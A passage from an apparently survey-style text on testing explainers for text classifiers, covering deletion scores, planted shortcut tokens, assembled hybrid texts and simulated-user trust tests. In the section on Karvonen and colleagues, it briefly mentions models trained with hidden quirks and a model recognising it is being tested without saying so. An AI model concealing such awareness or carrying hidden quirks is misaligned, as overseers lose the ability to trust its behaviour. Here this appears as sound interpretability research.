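| Second | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model scores higher only because it concentrates its weight on one word. The way a model combines words also affects the score. Edin and colleagues built two toy models, and the best possible average was 0.60 for the one that needs at least one word of a pair and 0.925 for the one that needs both.

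Real classifiers differ just as much. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that classifier and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

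Both additive models then get a perfect comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, and a 12-word text has about 479 million. For longer texts, an approximate search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. It took about a minute for a text of 100 words or word pieces and about ten minutes for one of 512.

Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after rescaling with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of explainers on the same classifier, but it ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 for rankings of classifiers, so some comparisons between classifiers changed drastically. Anyone who only wants to choose between explainers for one classifier can usually skip the rescaling.

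Even after rescaling, the best explainer reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier trained on IMDb reviews but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the explainers' assumptions, but they have not tested this.

### Some explainers optimise what the test measures

A word's omission score is by definition the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight, so an explainer that uses word omission will always get the top comprehensiveness score for one-word highlights. LIME has a weaker version of this advantage because it also learns its scores by deleting words and measuring how the probability changes. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* chooses LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, partly because they tend to do well on faithfulness tests, and then evaluates them with comprehensiveness and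 sufficiency.

Hase and colleagues built explainers that search directly for the set of words with the best score. The simplest tries random sets and keeps the best one. With about 1,000 runs of the classifier per explanation, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more careful search starts from several random sets, makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score. On BoolQ, it reached a comprehensiveness of 73, compared with 56 for random search and 52 for LIME.

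Searching directly for the words that give the best score is fine if the score is what the user wants. For example, it is the right way to find the ten words whose deletion would lower the probability most. Hase and colleagues accept such optimisation once the classifier has been trained on texts with missing words. But a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the explainer has captured anything else about the classifier. If the classifier had no such training, the search may simply find fragments that produce odd outputs.

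### What did sufficiency capture in a test on human rationales?

In their November 2025 study, Kamp and colleagues also asked whether a good sufficiency score means a human rationale is informative in any wider sense. Their six datasets cover argument detection, sentiment, hate speech, inference between sentences, and two grammatical tasks. They trained four networks, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, three times per dataset from different random starting points.

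If rationales with good sufficiency scores are informative, they should be easier for a network to recognise, and training a classifier to focus on them should help it more. Kamp and colleagues found no relation between sufficiency and how well a network learned to identify the rationales. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency seemed to gain more from the extra training, but the rank correlation of −0.49 is based on six data points and could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other three networks showed at most a weak relation.

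Kamp and colleagues also looked at individual texts. They compared the tenth with the highest sufficiency values, where the rationale alone seemed least adequate, with the tenth with the lowest. They expected the classifiers to make more mistakes in the first group, but generally found fewer. When classifiers were taught with rationales, on the task where this had helped most, the accuracy gap between the two groups was 62 percentage points for BERT, 75 for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the unmarked words more than the strength of the marked ones, and they propose calling it "contextual impact".

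Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency as the correct label's probability given the full text minus its probability given the rationale. A value of 0.60 is possible only if the correct label's full-text probability is at least 0.60, which means the classifier got the text right. A value of −0.60 requires a full-text probability of 0.40 or less, which usually means the classifier got the text wrong. High values would therefore go with correct predictions even if the rationales were equally informative for every text.

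Their broader point does not depend on that pattern. Sufficiency is a difference between two probabilities, and the unmarked words affect only the first. If those words pull the classifier towards the wrong label, removing them improves the score without strengthening the rationale. The result for hate speech posts fits this reading less directly but matters in practice. For all four networks, sufficiency was again better with the more generous highlights, which included every word that any annotator had marked, than with highlights that included only the words all of them had marked.

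### Checks that do not depend on deletion alone

An older check tests whether an explanation changes when the classifier does. Researchers replace a trained network's internal numbers with random ones and run the explainer again. If the highlights stay the same, they cannot reflect anything the network learned. The "explainer" that marks words from a dictionary of praise would fail this check. Passing proves little, since an explainer that generates random scores on every run would also pass.

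In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) included a more demanding version among five tests. They compared pairs of networks with the same design, some trained and some with random weights, and measured how much their internal activity differed on each text. The more similar the activity, the more similar a good explainer's scores should be. A second test applies the same idea to pairs of texts in one network. The other three measure agreement with human marks, how well the scores indicate the classifier's confidence, and how much performance drops as the top 10%, 20% and so on of the words are deleted.

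Across three tasks and three types of network, gradient methods did best overall. In the same year, DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME did particularly well on deletion scores, so the choice of tests and classifiers evidently matters. The choice of test still mattered in a 2025 comparison on film reviews, where Dhaini and colleagues found that one method scored highest on faithfulness, another gave the simplest explanations and a third agreed best with people. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the published measures for all kinds of explanation into 41 groups and find no agreed standard.

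### What a good deletion score entitles a developer to say

If removing two randomly chosen words from Anna's review usually lowers the probability by 0.05, the developer can say that, under this method of removal, "Anna" and "superb" together influenced the classifier's output far more than most pairs of words. The claim is stronger if the classifier was trained on texts with gaps, and if replacing the words with placeholders gives the same result as cutting them out. Similar results for the name across many of Anna's reviews would be good reason to suspect a shortcut.

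The developer cannot conclude from the score that the two words are good reasons, or that the classifier ignored the others. A bad score would not prove that an explainer chose the wrong words either, since a redundant word may have hidden the effect of deleting them. To test whether an explainer misses words that the classifier used, someone has to know what those words are before the explainer runs.

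## Can a test be built in which the right words are known in advance?

We know the classifier in the Anna example used her name, because the example's inventor decided that it did. Researchers can get close to this certainty with real classifiers by choosing one simple enough to read, planting a word that the classifier has to use, assembling texts from pieces with known labels, or picking a task whose definition settles which part of the text matters. None of these methods needs an annotator to mark words, but each depends on an assumption about what the classifier does.

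### Classifiers simple enough to read

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two types of classifier whose reasoning is easy to follow. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each word, and a decision tree checks for particular words one at a time. The researchers trained both types on book reviews and on DVD reviews, using 1,600 reviews from each set for training and 400 for testing. They limited the classifiers so that no prediction used more than ten words, and treated those words as the right answer. Each explainer could select up to ten words and was scored on recall, the share of the right words it selected.

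LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. A greedy explainer, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, had much lower recall on the decision trees. Removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output, so the greedy method often had no basis for choosing which word to remove.

Recall doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the test is easier than it sounds. If a classifier used three words, an explainer could name those three and seven irrelevant ones and still score 100%. Logistic regression also suits LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a short linear formula, because logistic regression is almost such a formula already. The decision trees were a fairer challenge. The weakest assumption is that an explainer that works for these classifiers will also work for a neural network, which may combine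 hundreds of words and take their order into account. A high score is therefore only modest evidence that LIME works on the classifiers people need explained, although a low score would have counted heavily against it.

### Planting a word that the classifier has to use

Researchers can't read off which words a neural network uses, but they can control its training data. Adding a word that gives away the label is not enough. If every positive training review contained "Anna", a network could still learn to rely on words like "superb" instead.

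Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out this fault in an earlier experiment with pictures of dogs and birds, in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. They found that a network trained on those pictures could do well from the background alone or from the animal alone, so nobody could say which one a correct explanation should highlight. Their own procedure removes the alternative:

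1. Take 12,000 beer reviews and replace their labels with positive or negative at random.
2. Change every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones.
3. Train a network on 10,000 of the reviews and measure its accuracy on 1,000 others.

Because the labels are random, the reviewers' opinions no longer help to predict them. A network that ignores the articles would be right about half the time. The trained network was right on more than 97% of the test reviews, which is practically impossible by luck, so it must have used the articles.

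The network's attention weights barely reflected this. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Zhou and colleagues then made the articles depend on the label in only one half of each review. As decoys, they changed all the articles in the other half to a single article chosen at random. When the useful articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One run produced a clear pattern that mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the network again. When the useful articles came second, they received about as much attention as the decoys.

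Zhou and colleagues had better results with networks that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Without decoys, nearly all of these networks selected the articles almost perfectly. With decoys, they still picked mostly articles, but they included some useless ones and missed some useful ones. Such networks are often described as faithful by design because the classification step receives only the selected words, but that step may ignore many of them.

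The price of this certainty is an odd classifier. A network trained on random labels has nothing to learn except the articles, whereas a real sentiment classifier has many clues to weigh. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, keep the original task and add the shortcut to it. They use three datasets: short film review snippets from SST, full reviews from IMDb, and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. To each they add artificial examples amounting to 20% of its original size. Each artificial example is a real text with special tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. They try three kinds of shortcut:

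- A single token gives the label. One token means label 0, and another means label 1.
- A token gives the label only if a second special token is also present.
- Two tokens give the label by their order. If the first token comes before the second, the label is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also insert one of the tokens into some of the ordinary training texts without changing their labels, so the network learns that one token alone does not indicate the label.

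Two checks then establish that the network uses the shortcut. On a test set made entirely of artificial examples, networks trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Networks trained on the original data alone were right 50% of the time on the same examples, so the ordinary words in them gave no useful information about the label. Accuracy on normal texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it gives controlled knowledge of what a model relies on, which human marks alone cannot give.

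Bastings and colleagues score an explainer by taking as many of its top-ranked tokens as the shortcut has planted tokens, and measuring what fraction of them were planted. They then average this precision over all the artificial test examples. The table gives the results on IMDb reviews for BERT and an older LSTM. "Gradient size" and "gradient times input" are two ways of reducing a word's rates of change to one score. LIME used 3,000 copies of each text.

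| Network | Explainer | Single token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On the LSTM, all three explainers were perfect when the shortcut was a single planted token and got worse when it needed two. A test with only single-token shortcuts would have given no reason to choose between them. On BERT, LIME also got worse when the shortcut needed more than a single token. The drop was largest for toxic comments, where its precision fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.59 for a token plus context.

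A precision of 0.50 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the explainer finds one token every time and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also measure how far down the ranking a reader must go to find both. For the LSTM on toxic comments with an ordered pair, gradient size had a precision of 0.56, and a simple average of the rates of change had 0.60. The second method had slightly higher precision, but a reader needed 21 tokens on average to find the pair, compared with 13 for the first.

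LIME's results also depended on its settings. With BERT and a single token in toxic comments, its precision rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. On average, LIME did worse when it deleted words, as its standard version does, than when it replaced them with a placeholder.

A sentiment classifier could legitimately use "superb" alongside a planted token that also means "positive". Bastings and colleagues repeated the tests on texts where the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. A harder problem is that the planted tokens are unlike ordinary words, because they never occurred in the original data and the shortcut predicts the label without exception. Each result also comes from a single training run, which is a real limitation because attention varied a lot between runs in the beer experiment.

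### Texts assembled from labeled pieces

Poerner and colleagues train a network on ordinary texts, without planting anything in them. They then shuffle sentences from the test texts, join them ten at a time and have the network classify each hybrid. If the network assigns a hybrid newsgroup post to electronics, its evidence should come from a sentence in an original electronics post. An explainer scores a hit if its top-ranked word is in such a sentence. Unlike in a comparison with human marks, an explainer can also score a hit by correctly ranking a shortcut such as "Anna" first, provided the name comes from a positive review.

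The researchers tested five types of network on newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews. They discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences, which removed 14 to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids but almost none of the Yelp ones. The best explainer overall was their own version of LIME, which shows the network short runs of one to six words instead of the scattered words that remain after deletion. The word it ranked highest was in a sentence of the predicted class 91 to 94% of the time on Yelp and 83 to 89% on newsgroups. A randomly chosen word was in such a sentence 66 to 70% of the time on Yelp and about 20% on newsgroups. The Yelp result is less impressive than it looks because, with only two classes, a large part of each hybrid usually counts as correct.

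One version of gradient size scored between 57 and 74% on Yelp, about the same as choosing a word at random. Bastings and colleagues later found gradient size excellent for BERT, a type of network that did not exist when Poerner and colleagues ran their tests. The two results are compatible, since gradient size also did badly on the LSTM with two-token shortcuts. But it would have been wrong to reject the method for BERT based on the 2018 results.

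The assumption behind hybrids is that every sentence contains evidence for the class of the text it came from. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, since a positive review can contain a complaint and will almost certainly contain neutral sentences. They argue that these exceptions make the absolute scores unreliable but still allow explainers to be compared. That is reasonable if the exceptions affect all explainers about equally. The test also gives an explainer the same credit for picking "the" as for picking "superb" in the same sentence, so it checks only roughly where the evidence is.

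The second test is more exact and leaves the text unaltered. A network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the correct clue for a singular verb is the subject, "link", which grammar software can find automatically. On about 1.4 million sentences that the networks got right, the LIME variant ranked the subject first only 62 to 67% of the time. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have done as well. The variant uses runs of words that are too short to connect a distant subject to its verb. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the words, reached 86 to 91%.

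The agreement test, too, does not always have a single right word. In "few if any events in history", both "few" and "events" are good clues that a plural verb will follow. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extends the test to newer language models and provides a dataset for it.

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) refines the hybrid idea by counting all the scores instead of only the top one. It uses "mosaics" of two or four texts, half from the class to be explained and half from other classes, all of which the network classifies correctly on their own. Positive scores should fall on the texts from the class being explained, and negative scores on the others. The TextFocus score is the share of the total that falls in the right place, adjusted for length.

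In a mosaic of "the acting is superb" and "the plot is dull", an explainer for the label "positive" might score "superb" 0.4, "acting" −0.1, "dull" −0.3 and "plot" 0.1. The scores for "superb" and "dull" have the correct sign for their sentences, and their absolute values add up to 0.7. The absolute values of the other two add up to 0.2. The TextFocus score is therefore 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Random scores would get about 0.5.

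Mariotti and colleagues tested six explainers on a small relative of BERT, using three datasets. LIME scored 0.85 to 0.90. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, scored 0.83 to 0.94. The other four, including gradient times input, scored close to 0.5. To check the test itself, the researchers replaced the network's internal numbers with random ones, and the average score for integrated gradients dropped from 0.91 to 0.51.

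Joining texts could also change how the network treats them. Repeating one sentence several times in a mosaic produced very similar word rankings in every position, with an average similarity of about 0.9 on a scale up to 1. This suggests that position matters little, but it doesn't show that the network treats a sentence the same way next to one with the opposite opinion. Swapping the order of sentences from different classes also made no significant difference, though the classifier still had to judge a kind of text that nobody writes.

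### A task whose definition settles the answer

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) builds a classification task from question-answering data, which already records where each answer is. The classifier receives a question and a passage and decides whether the passage contains the answer. When it correctly classifies a passage as containing the answer, the explanation should point to the sentence with the answer.

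QUACKIE scores explanations by sentence because the answer alone would not be enough to show that the passage answers the question. If the question is about the capital of France and the passage contains "The capital of France is Paris", a reader who doesn't already know the answer needs the words around "Paris" to see that the question is answerable. Explainers that score words therefore have to combine their scores for each sentence, so QUACKIE cannot be used to check whether they rank the words within a sentence correctly.

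The method assumes that one sentence is enough to answer each question. This was true for 86.4% of questions in an analysis of the original question-answering dataset. Rychener and colleagues tested their two networks by deleting text. On Wikipedia passages, keeping only the answer sentence lowered the average probability of "answerable" by 0.03 and 0.04, while removing that sentence lowered it by 0.62 and 0.70. They conclude that the sentence is necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

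The word "necessary" is too strong. The first network's probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that its output was still "yes" for well over a third of the passages after the answer was removed. In those cases it may have relied on other sentences, or it may tend to output "yes" for any passage on the right topic. An explainer that faithfully highlighted another sentence would lose points. The task's definition determines where the answer is, but it can't guarantee how a network finds it.

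On the Wikipedia passages, the best simple gradient method picked the right sentence 75% of the time for one network and 91% for the other. LIME did so 58% and 70% of the time, and random choice about 25%. Rychener and colleagues advise developers to use a network's internals when they have access to them. But they could run LIME with only 100 copies per passage, one fiftieth of the default, and its results had improved greatly between 10 and 100 copies. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well LIME would do with the default number.

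Their gradient method sums the rates of change for each word. Averaging those rates would rank the words the same way, yet the averaged gradient scored near chance in TextFocus and had a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 for BERT in the planted-shortcut tests. The networks and tasks differed, and the software may have handled minus signs differently. Whatever the reason, a good score on one of these tests does not guarantee a good score on another.

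### From planted words to natural evidence

Planted tests are most convincing when one or two tokens fully determine the label. In ordinary text, the evidence is usually more spread out. A review may be positive because it uses the word "superb", mildly compliments the script and contains no complaints, and a network may combine all three.

When several clues matter, the right answer becomes unclear. Zhou and colleagues examined this with bird photographs by gradually making the original labels more informative again, so that a network could use both the bird and a planted mark such as a watermark. They note that no standard definition then exists for how much credit each part deserves. They could only calculate a permissible range from one set of principles for dividing credit, and many explanations fell outside it.

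They also tested LIME and its relative SHAP on the photographs, but not on text. Even when the planted change was the only clue, none of the explainers consistently concentrated their scores on the altered area. SHAP did best, with 69% of its total score in areas that covered 40% of the image on average. The explainers were also often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although a network can learn from either. This is a basic limitation of highlights for text, since there is no word to highlight when a classifier calls a review negative because Anna's name is missing.

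Bastings and colleagues chose their two-token shortcuts because natural ones can take this form. Earlier research had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". No single word in that phrase signals a bad review. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants shortcuts in film reviews but also applies the explainers to negative reviews without planted shortcuts. For one that ends with "Rating: 4/10", a method called HTA ranked "10" first, while LIME ranked "vampire" first. The rating is the more likely influence, given the earlier research, but nobody planted it, so neither explainer has been proved right.

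A planted test is therefore most useful when it resembles the suspected problem. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers train networks that are certain to use a known feature and check whether the explainer reveals it. A developer who suspects that a review classifier relies on names could add reviews containing an invented name that predicts the label only when it follows the words "Posted by". An explainer that misses this name is a poor choice for finding real ones. One that ranks it first has passed a relevant test, but real names may predict the label less reliably and share their influence with other words.

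### Is a test worthwhile if nobody needs its answers?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, study natural behaviour by a different route. They examine chat models instead of text classifiers, and judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict what the model would do if someone edited the prompt. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, 30 times each.
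2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The second model makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes the frequency of the behaviour.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effects of the edits as the truth, rather than the investigating model's written explanation. An edit counts as important if it changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as unimportant if it changed it by at most 15.

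They used these results to test three tools that read a model's internal activity and describe it in words or as a list of features. A strong language model, acting as the predictor, received a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would matter. Its score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen important edit above an unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 edits, it scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of the tools. Two other predictors didn't improve with the tools either, and one of them did much worse with two of the tools.

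The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues think those quirks were easier to find because they left traces in the model's activity that were unrelated to the prompt. A natural cause is usually in the prompt itself, and the hard part is recognizing that it matters. In a sample of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly connected the cause to the behaviour in only three. This is the clearest evidence that success with planted causes may not carry over to natural ones, though it comes from tools quite different from LIME.

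The edits were more useful as training data. Before training, when a small model was asked whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer, it answered yes every time. After training on other edits, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it had not. The model may not have been observing its own reasoning, because in a separate comparison, another model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

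A tool that predicts the result of an edit has no direct use, because anyone who can send prompts to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and argue that it is largely unavoidable. Explanations are most valuable where no experiment can check them, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested but did not mention it, and no test with known answers can cover such cases. They think a useful substitute is a test with clear answers whose questions have the same form as the real ones. Improvement on that test may be a reason to trust a tool more elsewhere, and failure is a bad sign for harder cases.

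Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. If an explainer can't find a word that a network is known to use, there is little reason to rely on it when nobody knows the answer. Passing is evidence that the explainer will work in real use only to the extent that the test resembles that use, and Karvonen and colleagues give the same caution about their own proxy. Unlike planted tokens, their edits at least cover a wide range of causes that nobody chose beforehand.

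## How can trust be tested with simulated users?

People often consult an explanation to make a decision, such as whether to act on a prediction or which of two classifiers to use. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations lead to the right decision about trust. This test doesn't require marks showing which words justify each label. The experimenter only needs to know whether a prediction deserves trust, and can find out by choosing a list of bad words in advance and running the classifier without them. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the person with a simulated user, a fixed rule that turns an explanation into a decision, so they could repeat the test hundreds of times.

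### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that justifies this attitude. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) points out that a person's trust may not match the system's trustworthiness, because trust also depends on factors such as the person's expertise and personality. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes how too much trust leads people to over-rely on a system and too little leads them to neglect a good one.

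*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness could change the trust. Someone who trusts every prediction will often be right, but this trust is unwarranted because it would be just as strong if the classifier used only names.

Explanations can also change trust when the classifier stays the same. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports a user study in which domain experts were very likely to trust a classifier if its explanation didn't mention race or gender, although experts who saw how it actually worked found it untrustworthy. A high trust rating is therefore no evidence of a good explanation unless the experimenter knows independently whether the classifier deserves trust.

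### Discounting words that are known to be bad

The first simulation uses the same book and DVD reviews as the LIME paper's recall test on readable classifiers. It works as follows:

1. The researchers declare 25% of the words untrustworthy at random.
2. They remove these words from a test review and classify it again. If the label changes, the original prediction counts as untrustworthy, and otherwise it counts as trustworthy.
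3. The simulated user receives an explanation of up to ten words and knows which words are untrustworthy.
4. It removes the untrustworthy words from LIME's linear formula. If the formula's label changes, the user mistrusts the prediction.

In the Anna review, LIME gave "Anna" a score of 0.25 and "superb" 0.15. Suppose its formula gives the full review the correct probability of 0.95, and only "Anna" is on the list of bad words. Without "Anna", the formula gives 0.70, which is still positive, so the simulated user trusts the prediction. This is the right decision, because the classifier also returns 0.70 without the name. "Trustworthy" here means only that the label stays the same when the bad words are removed. The name may still have had a large influence, and the label may even be wrong.

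Because the list is random, it could also include "superb". Without both words, the classifier returns 0.45 and the label changes. LIME's formula gives 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, which would keep the label, so the simulated user wrongly trusts the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues score these decisions with F1, computed over predictions instead of words. Precision is the share of trusted predictions that are trustworthy, and recall is the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusts. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions are trustworthy and the user trusts 82, including 78 of the trustworthy ones. Precision is then 78/82, or about 0.95, recall is 78/80, or about 0.98, and F1 is about 0.96.

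Each cell gives the average F1 over 100 runs, multiplied by 100, first for books and then for DVDs. Parzen is an older method that uses gradients of an approximation to the classifier. A support vector machine is another standard type of classifier.

| Explainer | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 14.6 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 14.3 | 14.7 / 14.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 |
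| Greedy removal | 53.7 / 52.4 | 47.4 / 58.1 | 45.0 / 46.6 | 53.3 / 55.1 |
| Parzen | 84.0 / 87.0 | 87.6 / 81.7 | 94.3 / 94.2 | 92.3 / 87.3 |
| LIME | 96.6 / 96.6 | 94.5 / 91.8 | 96.2 / 96.1 | 96.7 / 95.6 |

LIME did best in all eight comparisons, but its large lead over greedy removal is misleading because the simulated user judged the two methods by different rules. Greedy and random explanations don't give words scores that the user could subtract, so the user mistrusted a prediction whenever its explanation contained a single bad word. With a quarter of all words marked as bad, ten randomly chosen words include no bad ones only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so a user who follows this rule will mistrust almost every prediction, whatever the classifier does.

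The rule would also fail in the Anna example if only her name were on the list. Greedy removal would select "Anna" and "superb" because removing both changes the label, so the user would reject a prediction that counts as trustworthy. Parzen is a fairer comparison for LIME because the explanations from both methods were treated the same way. LIME scores 1.9 to 12.6 points higher than Parzen.

The table also lacks a user who trusts every prediction. If 80 of 100 predictions are trustworthy, such a user has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89 without reading any explanations. With 90 trustworthy predictions, F1 would be 0.95. Removing a random quarter of the words may well leave most labels unchanged, so scores in the nineties are hard to interpret without knowing how many labels changed.

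The simulation is also a kind of deletion test, with the same bias towards LIME and the same problem of unnatural texts.

### Choosing between two classifiers

The second simulation is closer to the newsgroup problem, in which a classifier looks good on the available data by learning clues that won't be there in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class.

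If the classes are the same size, a training review with one of these words has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the class where the word is more common. The words therefore help predict the class in the training data but not in the test data. This shortcut is weaker than a planted token that always identifies the label, and probably more realistic.

The researchers then trained pairs of random forests, each with 30 decision trees, until they found two whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but by at least 5 points on the test data. There were only 320 validation reviews, so the two classifiers must have got the same number right. The simulated user had to pick the better classifier from explanations of a few validation reviews. It marked any artificial words in those explanations as untrustworthy, used the method of the first simulation to count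 how many validation predictions depended on them, and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions.

The result depends partly on which reviews the user sees. Ribeiro and colleagues compared a random selection with a procedure they call submodular pick, which looks for explanations that together cover the most important words. If $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in the explanation of review $i$, the importance of the word is

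$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

The coverage of a set of reviews is the sum of $I_j$ over all words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure repeatedly adds the review that increases coverage most, so it tends not to choose a second review whose explanation repeats the first.

Over 800 runs, the simulated user picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with greedy removal, regardless of how the reviews were chosen. LIME with submodular pick did best, and its advantage over random selection was especially large when the user saw only a few reviews. Parzen was only slightly better than guessing, although it had done well in the first simulation.

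Even a perfect explainer might not always identify the classifier with the higher test accuracy. The test set had 400 reviews, so a 5-point gap in accuracy is 20 reviews. Training pairs until such a gap appears will sometimes select a classifier that was lucky on those reviews instead of one that relies less on the artificial words.

### The simulated user already knows what is wrong

Both simulations replace the missing rationale dataset with a list of words to distrust, so they skip the hardest part of the task for a real person, which is recognising that a word is bad. In the second simulation, an explanation must at least show the user an artificial word, but the user then always recognises it as bad. The simulations therefore test whether an explainer reveals a known fault, but not whether a person who sees "Anna" highlighted would suspect that anything is wrong.

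In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog photographs for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on an artificial signal that the researchers had added to the training images. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible signals of this kind.

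Without an explanation, both groups gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4. In the uninformed group, the median fell to 3 with each of the three types of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. Even among people who knew what to look for, the median was 3 with heatmaps, which highlight influential parts of an image. It fell to 2 only with a method that reports how much a classifier depends on a named concept.

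This is serious evidence against assuming that people will recognise a fault, though it comes from images rather than text. A name or an email header may be easier to recognise as irrelevant than a pattern in a heatmap. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran text experiments with people, but those need to be examined separately.

### Simulated users that learn

A simulated user doesn't need a list of bad words if it can learn from examples. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) built such a user in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, in reply to Adebayo and colleagues. For each of several artificial signals, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They then trained the simulated user, another program, to tell from a single explanation which kind of classifier had produced it, and tested it on explanations from 60 classifiers they had held back.

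On one set of simple shapes, the program was right at least 98% of the time with heatmaps, even for images that had no artificial signal and came from classes unrelated to it. People would see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps. On a second set, its accuracy for such images was only 59 to 69%. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about a shortcut that people can't perceive. But their program was trained on thousands of labeled explanations involving the same signal, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have. Its success is therefore consistent with the finding that people fail to use this information.

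Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose training a program to simulate a user as a cheap way to decide which explainers to test with people. The program gets the same information as a human participant and learns to answer the same question. The table shows two of their tasks, which use numerical data or personal records instead of text. In the first, participants judged whether a model would predict a higher price for a piece of furniture if it were longer. In the second, they judged whether some ages in a model's training data had been replaced by the average age. Twenty people worked with each type of information.

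| Task | Information provided | Trained program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture price | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Furniture price | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Furniture price | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Faulty ages | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| Faulty ages | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Faulty ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The program identified the most helpful explainer in both tasks, but it greatly overestimated how well people would do. LIME was clearly best for one question and little help with the other, so an explainer that helps with one decision may not help with another. Chen and colleagues warn that their method doesn't check whether an explanation is faithful, and that the program lacks people's cognitive biases.

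In a later study of fraud detection, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that no explainer helped the simulated users more than having no explanation, which matched an earlier study with people. The researchers see this match as initial support for simulated users, but the support is weak because a simulated user that couldn't use explanations at all would have produced the same match.

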